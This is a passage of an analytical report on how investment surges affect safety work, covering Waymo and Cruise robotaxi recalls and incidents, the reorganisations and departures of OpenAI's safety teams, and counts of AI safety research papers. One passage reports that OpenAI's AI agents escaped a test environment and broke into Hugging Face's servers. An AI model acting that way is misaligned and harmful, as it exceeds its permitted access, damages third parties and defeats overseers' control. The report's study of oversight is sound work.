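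Remote assistance had drawn little public attention until Cruise's suspension. The *New York Times* then reported that Cruise's staff had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt answered that the cars were receiving remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. A robotaxi company has to pay for remote staff because it can't operate without them, but it can open before anyone outside the company knows how often those staff make mistakes.

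In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's school bus recall had worked. The review covers 2,895 cars. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, so later changes may have helped.

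Another federal investigation concerns a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. In its defense, Waymo said that its car hit the child at under 6 miles per hour and that an attentive human driver would have done so at about 14 (quoted in Education Week, 2026). The estimate for a human driver comes from Waymo's own peer-reviewed model. NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact, which the Cruise case had given it reason to do.

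Waymo's freeway service followed a similar sequence. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It recalled thousands of cars in June 2026 after some drove past closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Eleven more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 9. From November 11, the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety." Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo must show it can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it may return. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that nobody was hurt in these incidents and that Waymo also stopped freeway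 rides in its other markets, which the order did not require.

Crash rates do not clearly capture these failures. A car that passes a school bus or drives past road workers without hitting anyone adds nothing to the count. Most of the people at risk are not Waymo's customers, which fits the prediction that companies neglect shared harms until someone forces them to act. It fits only partly, because Waymo had built its cars to stop for school buses but opened the service before they did so reliably.

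More capital also increases the total number of rare mistakes because it pays for more cars. Waymo plans to use its new loan to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report relayed by Eastmoney (2026). If each car kept making a given mistake as often as before, the fleet would make it five times as often. A larger fleet also gives engineers more examples to learn from, and when they find a remedy, software can correct every car at once. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls of all 4,488 Waymo cars, one for a problem with closed freeway lanes and the other because the cars did not always stay stopped when police signaled them to. By the end of November 2026, Waymo had dealt with the first problem by keeping the cars off freeways but was still working on a remedy for the second.

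## Safety teams inside AI companies, 2015 to 2026

Cruise was about ten years old when it hired its first chief safety officer. OpenAI, by contrast, has employed safety researchers since its founding in 2015, according to Fortune (2024). Many of them worked on what the company called AGI safety, which is research on preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI) from causing a catastrophe. AGI means a single AI system as smart as any person. Since nobody had built AGI, these researchers were working on a delayed harm that would fall on everybody.

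A safety team is a group inside a company that works mainly on safety and has its own head and budget. OpenAI has formed and closed several since 2015, and former employees and journalists have described them in more detail than any rival's. This makes OpenAI the best case for studying what happens to safety teams during an investment surge, though the extra attention may make it look worse than companies that reveal less.

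### The first group and the founding of Anthropic

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its early tax filings described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Gioino, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, 2026). Its early safety researchers, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgments of its behavior. OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which follows instructions. Some early safety work therefore helped solve a problem that stood in the way of a product.

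In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The next year OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. Amodei and several colleagues left in late 2020 and early 2021 and founded a rival, Anthropic. Amodei later said they left because they had a different view of how to develop AI safely, and denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason.

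OpenAI lost experienced safety researchers, but the field may have gained. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in May 2021, so investors were now paying for safety research at a second company. They were also funding a strong new competitor, which could make the AI race more dangerous by narrowing the leader's advantage, however much Anthropic's founders cared about safety.

### Superalignment and the promise of compute

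OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two months later Microsoft agreed to invest billions more dollars in the company. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Its task was to find ways to align AI systems smarter than all humans combined, which means making them pursue the aims their developers or users intend. OpenAI said nobody knew how to do this.

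OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and study AI models, was scarce. The promise counted only compute that OpenAI had already secured, so the amount was fixed. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. The team would get 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company's use later grew to 500 units a year, the team's 5 units would be 1 percent of it. An investment surge could therefore have made the team's share very small even if OpenAI had kept its promise exactly.

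OpenAI did not keep its promise to give its Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power, according to six people familiar with the team who spoke to Fortune. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team received far less, through an ordinary budget that managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. One person said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 5 percent of the total each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the second reading, OpenAI could still have been on schedule when it closed the team less than a year after making the promise, but the closure meant the team never received the later compute.

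The team did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute prevented the team's more ambitious projects.

This is some of the best evidence of crowding out in the history of AI. A company with a lot of new money had publicly promised resources to one safety problem, and the people working on it say they did not get them. However, the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. A power struggle might explain the shortage instead. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of the sources said that getting compute became harder after that, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue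 for it. A sixth disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the power struggle can't be the main cause.

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, the day after OpenAI introduced the model GPT-4o. Leike resigned that week, saying that OpenAI had prioritized "shiny products" over safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

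Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing over theoretical ways of controlling future ones. That may be sensible, since engineers can measure faults in a model that exists. It also shifts effort from a problem that doesn't delay releases toward problems that could embarrass the company at its next launch, as the prediction about surges suggests.

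### The researchers who left in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on preparing for AGI, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing trust in its leaders. In August he told Fortune that the number of people working on AGI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one critic's estimate, and it excludes employees who worked on more immediate problems, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, but it is one of the few public counts. OpenAI was hiring quickly at the time, so if Kokotajlo is right, the share of its staff working on AGI safety fell even faster than the number.

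Until May 2024, departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the clause. The agreement still gave people a strong reason to leave quietly, so public complaints from before May 2024 are probably an incomplete record.

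Many of those who left continued to work on safety elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had led alignment work, though Schulman moved again within six months. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in September 2024 (ITPro, *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*). During a surge, a safety researcher who is unhappy at one company can find another that will fund the same work. This was much harder for gene therapy researchers after investors lost interest. The number of resignations at OpenAI therefore overstates the loss to the field, though it may be a fair measure of the loss to OpenAI, whose models the departing researchers could no longer examine from the inside.

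### AGI Readiness and mission alignment

In October 2024 OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. The money would become debt unless the company became a more conventional business and removed its limit on investors' profits. That month Miles Brundage resigned after more than six years. His team, AGI Readiness, had advised on policies to help the company and society at large (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and divided the other members among several teams.

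Altman had announced another group, the mission alignment team, on September 25, 2024, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By early 2026 OpenAI had closed the team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company in July 2026, after nine years of safety research.

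The closure of the mission alignment team is weak evidence about safety work, despite the team's name. The team explained the company's purpose to employees and the public, which may have influenced how carefully people worked but did not necessarily involve testing models or looking for faults in them. Closing it may have removed very little safety research, engineering, testing or oversight. AGI Readiness is harder to judge because its members studied what society would need before AGI arrived, but no product launch depended on their findings.

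OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, also left in July 2026, less than a year after joining. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* quotes a person familiar with the job as saying that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement. OpenAI responded that ethics did not belong to one person or team. Bakalar had made a similar argument at a conference, saying that an AI developer should never have just one person as its moral center, though a company can accept that principle and still employ an ethicist.

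### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team had a more practical task than Superalignment. It tested whether new models could help people cause a catastrophe, for instance by designing a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Roth (2023) reported the team's creation in *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI* in October 2023, about three months after OpenAI announced Superalignment. In December OpenAI published a framework that committed it to tracking such risks and protecting against them. If the company followed its own rules, a bad test result could delay a release, so Preparedness worked on problems that could block sales.

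OpenAI's preparedness team had several heads in under three years. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in spring 2025 to work on healthcare uses of AI. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, while a committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, decided what protections were necessary. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness.

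In July 2026 OpenAI reorganized its safety teams again. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told colleagues he was leaving. In a memo obtained by the journalist Zeff, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job covered both research and safety. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster and had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second such merger in less than two years. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, left the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

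That month OpenAI also disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of this disclosure. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of about $1 trillion, described the change as part of a "streamlining" process. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Brockman defended the reorganization as a way to integrate safety more deeply with model development.

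OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its earlier article and apologized in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), reporting that the only change was Scandinaro's loss of the top job. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

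| Question | Financial Times account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work continue? | Yes | Yes |
| Who leads it? | Separate senior staff for each subject, within existing teams | Separate research leaders for each subject, under the head of safety |
| Does a Preparedness team still exist? | No | Yes |

Both sides accept that OpenAI has divided the work by subject, but they disagree about whether the people doing it still form a team. The answer depends partly on how a team is defined. If Engadget is right about Scandinaro and nobody replaced him, Preparedness no longer has its own head, and OpenAI has not published a budget for it. Preparedness would then fail the usual test for a separate safety team, even if every member still had the same job. OpenAI had already described a similar arrangement in April 2025.

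Constantin argues that after the change no single team had a full view of a model's risks. This could matter when dangers combine. A cybersecurity specialist might accept a model that is good at hacking, assuming it can't act for long without help, while a specialist in self-improvement might accept the same model's ability to act independently because it doesn't otherwise seem dangerous. Someone has to consider both findings together. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do that, but they also have many other decisions to make.

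### The dismissals and the resignation of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

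Korbak said that managers had objected to the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed him, Korbak and Wang for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied leaking information to a news site and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

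Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and which rule they broke by sharing it. A company may have good reasons to protect details of a break-in. But unclear rules could do more harm than the loss of three people by discouraging employees from talking to outside investigators, who depend on their help, as the officials in the Cruise case did.

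David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned for a different reason. He announced his departure in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that his main complaint was the company's culture, which left too little room for care between launches, rather than a missing rule. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he describes his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then finding and fixing their problems. He argued that this guarantees some failures, and that each failure is worse when models are more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns,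 Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), TechCrunch's coverage of the resignation reported no connection with the dismissals.

Robinson called the culture broken, but Korbak and his colleagues wrote that they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of their dismissal. Both may be right, because a company can let employees speak freely and still release products too quickly for anyone to act on what they say. Robinson also wished for the rigor of a nuclear plant, though strict rules did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

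### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Safety teams at other companies are less well documented. Anthropic grew out of a dispute about safety and has hired some of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, but some of its own staff have left. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Sharma wrote that he had often seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions," but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The letter is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic was neglecting any particular problem. In the same week, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the risk that ChatGPT's planned advertising would lead it to manipulate users.

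In August 2024, members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote that the team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024, a total of about 90 percent in less than two years. During the same surge, Kokotajlo saw OpenAI's AGI safety staff fall by nearly half. The DeepMind figures are self-reported, and without the company's overall growth rate they don't show whether the team's share of the company rose. They do suggest that the surge did not force every company to cut this kind of research.

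In September 2022, when its revenue was falling, Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who had studied possible harms from its products. In November 2023, when its revenue was growing again and the AI boom was under way, it closed its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into the group building generative AI products. The 2022 closure makes it harder to attribute the 2023 one to the boom.

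Half of the founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left by February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026). The two most recent to leave posted friendly farewells, while Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Founders are not necessarily safety staff, so their departures show that xAI was unstable but are weak evidence about its safety work.

### Does closing a team reduce safety work?

At OpenAI, many of the changes came close to a funding round or a product launch.

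| Date | Safety teams at OpenAI | Money and products |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 2023 | Superalignment and Preparedness begin | Microsoft had invested billions more in January, and GPT-4 came out in March |
| May 2024 | Superalignment closes | GPT-4o |
| September to October 2024 | Mission alignment begins and AGI Readiness closes | $6.6 billion funding round |
| April 2025 | Several teams share preparedness work | Funding round of up to $40 billion two weeks earlier, and GPT-4.1 |
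| Early 2026 | Mission alignment closes | Plans for advertising in ChatGPT |
| July 2026 | All safety teams report to the head of research and safety | GPT-5.6 and preparations to sell shares to the public |

These dates are weak evidence because by 2024 OpenAI was releasing products so often that almost any reorganization would have come soon before or after a release. The same surge also crowded in safety work before crowding it out, since it created some of the teams that OpenAI later closed. Superalignment, for example, began after Microsoft's largest investment, and a small nonprofit is unlikely to have offered one team a fifth of its compute.

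A list of closed teams also doesn't show how much safety work stopped. Suppose a company closes a team of 25 people. Ten leave, and 15 join product groups, where each spends half their time on the old problem. Work on that problem has fallen 70 percent, from 25 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) to 7.5. If the product groups also hire 20 people to stop customers from misusing a chatbot, the company has 27.5 full-time equivalents of safety work, more than before the closure. Critics could accurately report that the company closed its safety team, even as it accurately reported having more safety staff than ever.

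Chen argues that safety staff who work alongside researchers can influence a model before the main decisions are made. This is plausible, because a separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, and any serious objection then means delay. Concern about safety at OpenAI also goes well beyond the safety teams, since 394 employees signed a petition on pacing the development of advanced AI. Safety teams with their own heads offer little protection if executives can say no to them, as Cruise's executives did to its safety staff.

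Moving safety staff into product groups risks having them work on whatever the next product needs. Uber and the Atomic Energy Commission both combined safety with other aims, and safety suffered. Such moves probably do the least harm to work that a launch depends on, such as tests for dangerous biological knowledge. They are more dangerous for research like Superalignment's, which might not be useful for years and has no product deadline.

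A few figures would do much to establish whether this happened at OpenAI. The most useful would be the full-time-equivalent staff and compute assigned to each safety problem, counted under the same rules before and after each reorganization. It would also help to know what former team members were working on six months later, and how often safety staff had delayed or changed a release. Counting safety reports is easier but less reliable, because the number depends partly on how a company classifies its products. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

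None of the five companies is known to publish such figures regularly. Most of the public numbers come from former employees, anonymous sources or a single team's account of its own growth. If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would have to publish audited accounts, but accounting rules do not require a company to report safety spending separately from its other research spending.

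## Which AI safety problems get researched, 2020 to 2026

AI companies, like universities, publish research papers, and several groups of researchers have sorted those papers by topic. All of the groups found that safety research grew quickly during the surge and that very little of it examined how AI affects people in ordinary use. Their other results often differ, mostly because they defined safety differently, as did the researchers who counted nanotechnology research.

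### Growth in papers

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for safety-related words. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9 percent of all papers at those conferences) and more than 2,000 in 2025 (12 percent). Safety papers rose in both number and share, so by this measure the investment surge did not crowd out safety research.

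Safety research grew more slowly than research on generative AI, the technology that investors were funding. The number of papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from about 900 to about 9,000 over the same three years. There were roughly seven safety papers for every ten on generative AI in 2022, but only about two for every ten in 2025. Some of the earlier safety papers concerned older kinds of AI, so the comparison is rough.

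Safety research grew much faster under a narrower definition. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety. These papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Silva classified papers on discrimination, privacy and similar harms separately as ethics, and these rose from 318 to 1,213. Together the two classes made up about 12 percent of papers in 2025, which matches the figure from Chalkidis and Søgaard, whose definition of safety includes discrimination and hate speech.

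Some critics argue that worry about future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Silva's figures don't support the simplest form of the argument, because the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent. Ethics might have grown faster without the competition, but a paper count can't show that. Growth in one field also does little for the other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that more than four in five collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

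### People and funders

The equivalent of about 400 full-time staff worked on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, by rough counts of staff at organizations in the field. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people working on policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. About 90 of the 600 technical researchers in 2025 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Most of the others worked at nonprofits, universities, start-ups and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which had about 50.

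These numbers are partly guesses based on staff pages and published work. The company figures are probably too low because they leave out employees who work on safety only part of the time, and the outside figures miss many academics and Chinese groups. The 2025 list also covers more organizations than the earlier one, so some of the growth comes from better counting. The field probably grew more slowly than the companies whose products it studies. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

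Outside the companies, a few donors provide much of the money for safety research. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, whose main backers are the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research. Governments also fund this work, and in 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That year OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling superhuman AI, so some of the money from the investment surge reached researchers who did not work for the companies.

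Donors with different concerns support different research. For instance, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for a study that criticizes companies for neglecting what happens after they release a model.

### Companies and universities compared

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and sorted them in four steps.

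1. They searched titles and abstracts for about two dozen words, such as "safety," "bias," "alignment" and "evaluation." About half of the papers contained at least one.
2. An OpenAI language model judged which of these papers were really about making AI safer or more reliable. That left 1,178.
3. A language model put each remaining paper into one of eight categories, including alignment, testing, ethics and bias, and risks after release.
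4. The researchers divided each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

Safety made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The study's tables give slightly different totals, but the companies' share is higher whichever totals are used. The companies were not neglecting published safety research as a whole, at least compared with universities.

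The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and most of this research studied models before release. Research on what models do in real use was much rarer. Strauss and colleagues used AI models to sort the testing papers and estimated that only 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with problems after release. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering systems, which block harmful requests and answers in a finished product.

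The researchers also searched all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, for words linked to high-risk uses and harms. They found matches in 67 of the company papers (4 percent) and 217 of the university papers (6 percent).

| Subject | University papers | Share of university output | Company papers | Share of company output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
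| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Behavioral effects, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |

Universities devoted more than twice as large a share of their research to misinformation and medicine as companies did, while companies devoted twice as large a share as universities to false statements and coding errors, which paying customers notice quickly. Both groups devoted the same tiny share to behavioral effects, and neither published anything on addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them. Because universities also neglected these topics, company incentives alone can't explain the gap.

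The keywords make these figures uncertain. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so one that mentioned only doctors and patients would not count. The behavioral list included reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted, even though this need not affect any user. Only 26 percent of the medical papers also counted as safety research, so many of the rest may have been about using AI in hospitals rather than its dangers there. The true shares could be higher or lower, but none of these subjects would be common unless the errors were enormous.

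### Research attention and experts' fears

Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10 papers on harm to users' thinking and mental health among about 18,000 conference papers in 2025. Across the years they studied, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of a person's own abilities through relying on AI. They also searched the technical documents that seven leading developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025. These documents covered discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, and covered weapons and cyberattacks more in the last two years, but rarely mentioned mental health or human thinking.

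The conferences also had few papers on catastrophic risks. In Silva's count, 72 percent of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 of 2,182 were about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, models that scheme or deceive, or ways of controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

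Judging whether researchers are neglecting the wrong problems requires a ranking of the problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks 24 risks using a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts saw one another's answers between rounds. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be over five years if companies and governments carried on as usual.

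| Risk | Experts' rating of severity | Published research |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49, joint highest | Silva: 11 papers on testing for them, 2020 to 2025 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49, joint highest | Silva: 1 paper on biological risk. Chalkidis and Søgaard: growing attention in company documents |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49, joint highest | Silva: 27 papers on all policy, governance and strategy |
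| Concentration of power | 3.47 | Included in the same 27 papers |
| False information | 3.44 | Chalkidis and Søgaard: one of the two most studied areas |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th of 24 | Chalkidis and Søgaard: about 10 papers on harm to thinking or mental health in 2025 |

Research attention matches the experts' ranking poorly, except on false information. Part of the mismatch is reasonable, because engineers can't solve the concentration of power by training a model differently, and few papers on it would therefore appear at technical conferences. The survey also didn't cover which risks were easiest to reduce, and a smaller risk with an easy remedy may deserve more research than a larger one that nobody knows how to reduce.

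The low rank for overreliance is some reason for researchers to ignore it, but it came eighth when the experts could choose any three risks that worried them most. The panel was also unusually worried in general. It gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if companies and governments took practical precautions. Many members had volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more concerned than their colleagues.

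### What paper counts miss

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several good reasons a company may have not to publish safety research. A safety method can also make a model more capable, so publishing it helps competitors. A paper on defending a model can teach attackers how to get around the defense. Some researchers don't want to spend weeks writing up a result. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may have been holding back research for competitive reasons. A fall in its safety papers would therefore not prove that it was doing less safety research.

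Some safety work is never published as a paper. In *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI describes monitoring how people use its models after release as one of four stages of its safety work. Even if hundreds of employees did this, paper counts would not include their work. Conference paper counts also miss tests for biological weapons knowledge that companies report only in the documents they publish with a new model, as they often do. Companies therefore do more work on catastrophic risk than the small number of conference papers suggests.

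Counting each paper equally also hides large differences in cost. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed a researcher whose planned study of people working with AI would have cost $300,000. Another researcher put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. About 1 percent of Silva's safety papers study people. At those prices, that 1 percent would have cost more than the other 99 percent combined. The prices probably aren't typical, and the lower one seems to leave out salaries, but studies of people could still account for much more than 1 percent of spending.

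Simple mistakes can also distort results. Delaney and colleagues corrected their count after finding that faulty code had excluded relevant papers. Language models also make errors when they classify papers. Silva ran samples through a second model, and a human reviewer judged 131 labels on which the two models disagreed, siding with the original label 96 times. Such errors could easily change a count of 28 papers, but they are unlikely to reverse a finding that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated measurements.

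### Why researchers choose these problems

Ease of measurement best explains which problems get researched, because it affects both companies and universities. A researcher can run a thousand test questions through a model overnight and get a score. To learn whether a chatbot weakens people's judgment, the researcher has to recruit people, obtain ethical approval, follow them for months and compare them with people who did not use it. Budish, Roin and Williams found that drug companies avoid slow trials for early cancers for similar reasons. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that a violent image is easy to recognize, whereas harm to thinking may appear only over many conversations.

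Researchers' accounts support this explanation. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and found that they wanted to do more research with human participants than they were doing. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money and difficulty finding participants. Some students had supervisors who discouraged such work. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study of people and longed to return to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The sample came largely from one conference, and those who answered may value this kind of research more than others in the field do.

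Commercial value better explains how companies' research differs from universities'. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39 percent, was about better ways of training models on human feedback, which also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company. None were about interactions between AI systems or methods of controlling an untrustworthy model. But 24 percent were about interpretability, which had less obvious commercial use, so profit was not the only motive.

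Universities might neglect the same problems because they follow the companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how the center of AI research has moved to private laboratories with more data, computing power and engineers. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that academics now spend much of their time examining or improving what those laboratories make. This could lead academics to adopt the companies' priorities even though academics have no products to sell. Company influence can't fully explain what universities study, though, because they still gave much more attention to misinformation, medicine and bias.

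Strauss and colleagues also think belief in catastrophic risk has led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger and to overlook the product and its users. This belief helped create alignment research and motivates some of the field's largest donors. But if it determined what researchers studied, there would probably be more than 28 conference papers on subjects such as biological risk and scheming. The belief may explain why money went into alignment and interpretability in the first place, while ease of measurement influenced which questions researchers then pursued.

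Access to data matters most for research on the effects of products already in use. Companies can see how hundreds of millions of people talk to their chatbots. Outside researchers usually have to rely on news reports, small collections of chats that users agreed to share, or their own experiments. Companies have a reason not to publish what they see, because a record of harm could become evidence in court. Anthropic has published research using Clio, a tool that finds patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy, but Strauss and colleagues note that the research covered Anthropic's own app and not the products other businesses build on its models.

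Regulation can make a company test for a problem without producing much new research on it. Chalkidis and Søgaard think laws against discrimination and illegal content help explain why developers' documents covered those subjects from the start. But the same companies published little research on ethics and bias. A company that must show its model is not grossly biased can run an existing test and report the score, much as nuclear companies in the 1970s concentrated on meeting the rules already in place.

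### After the chatbot lawsuits

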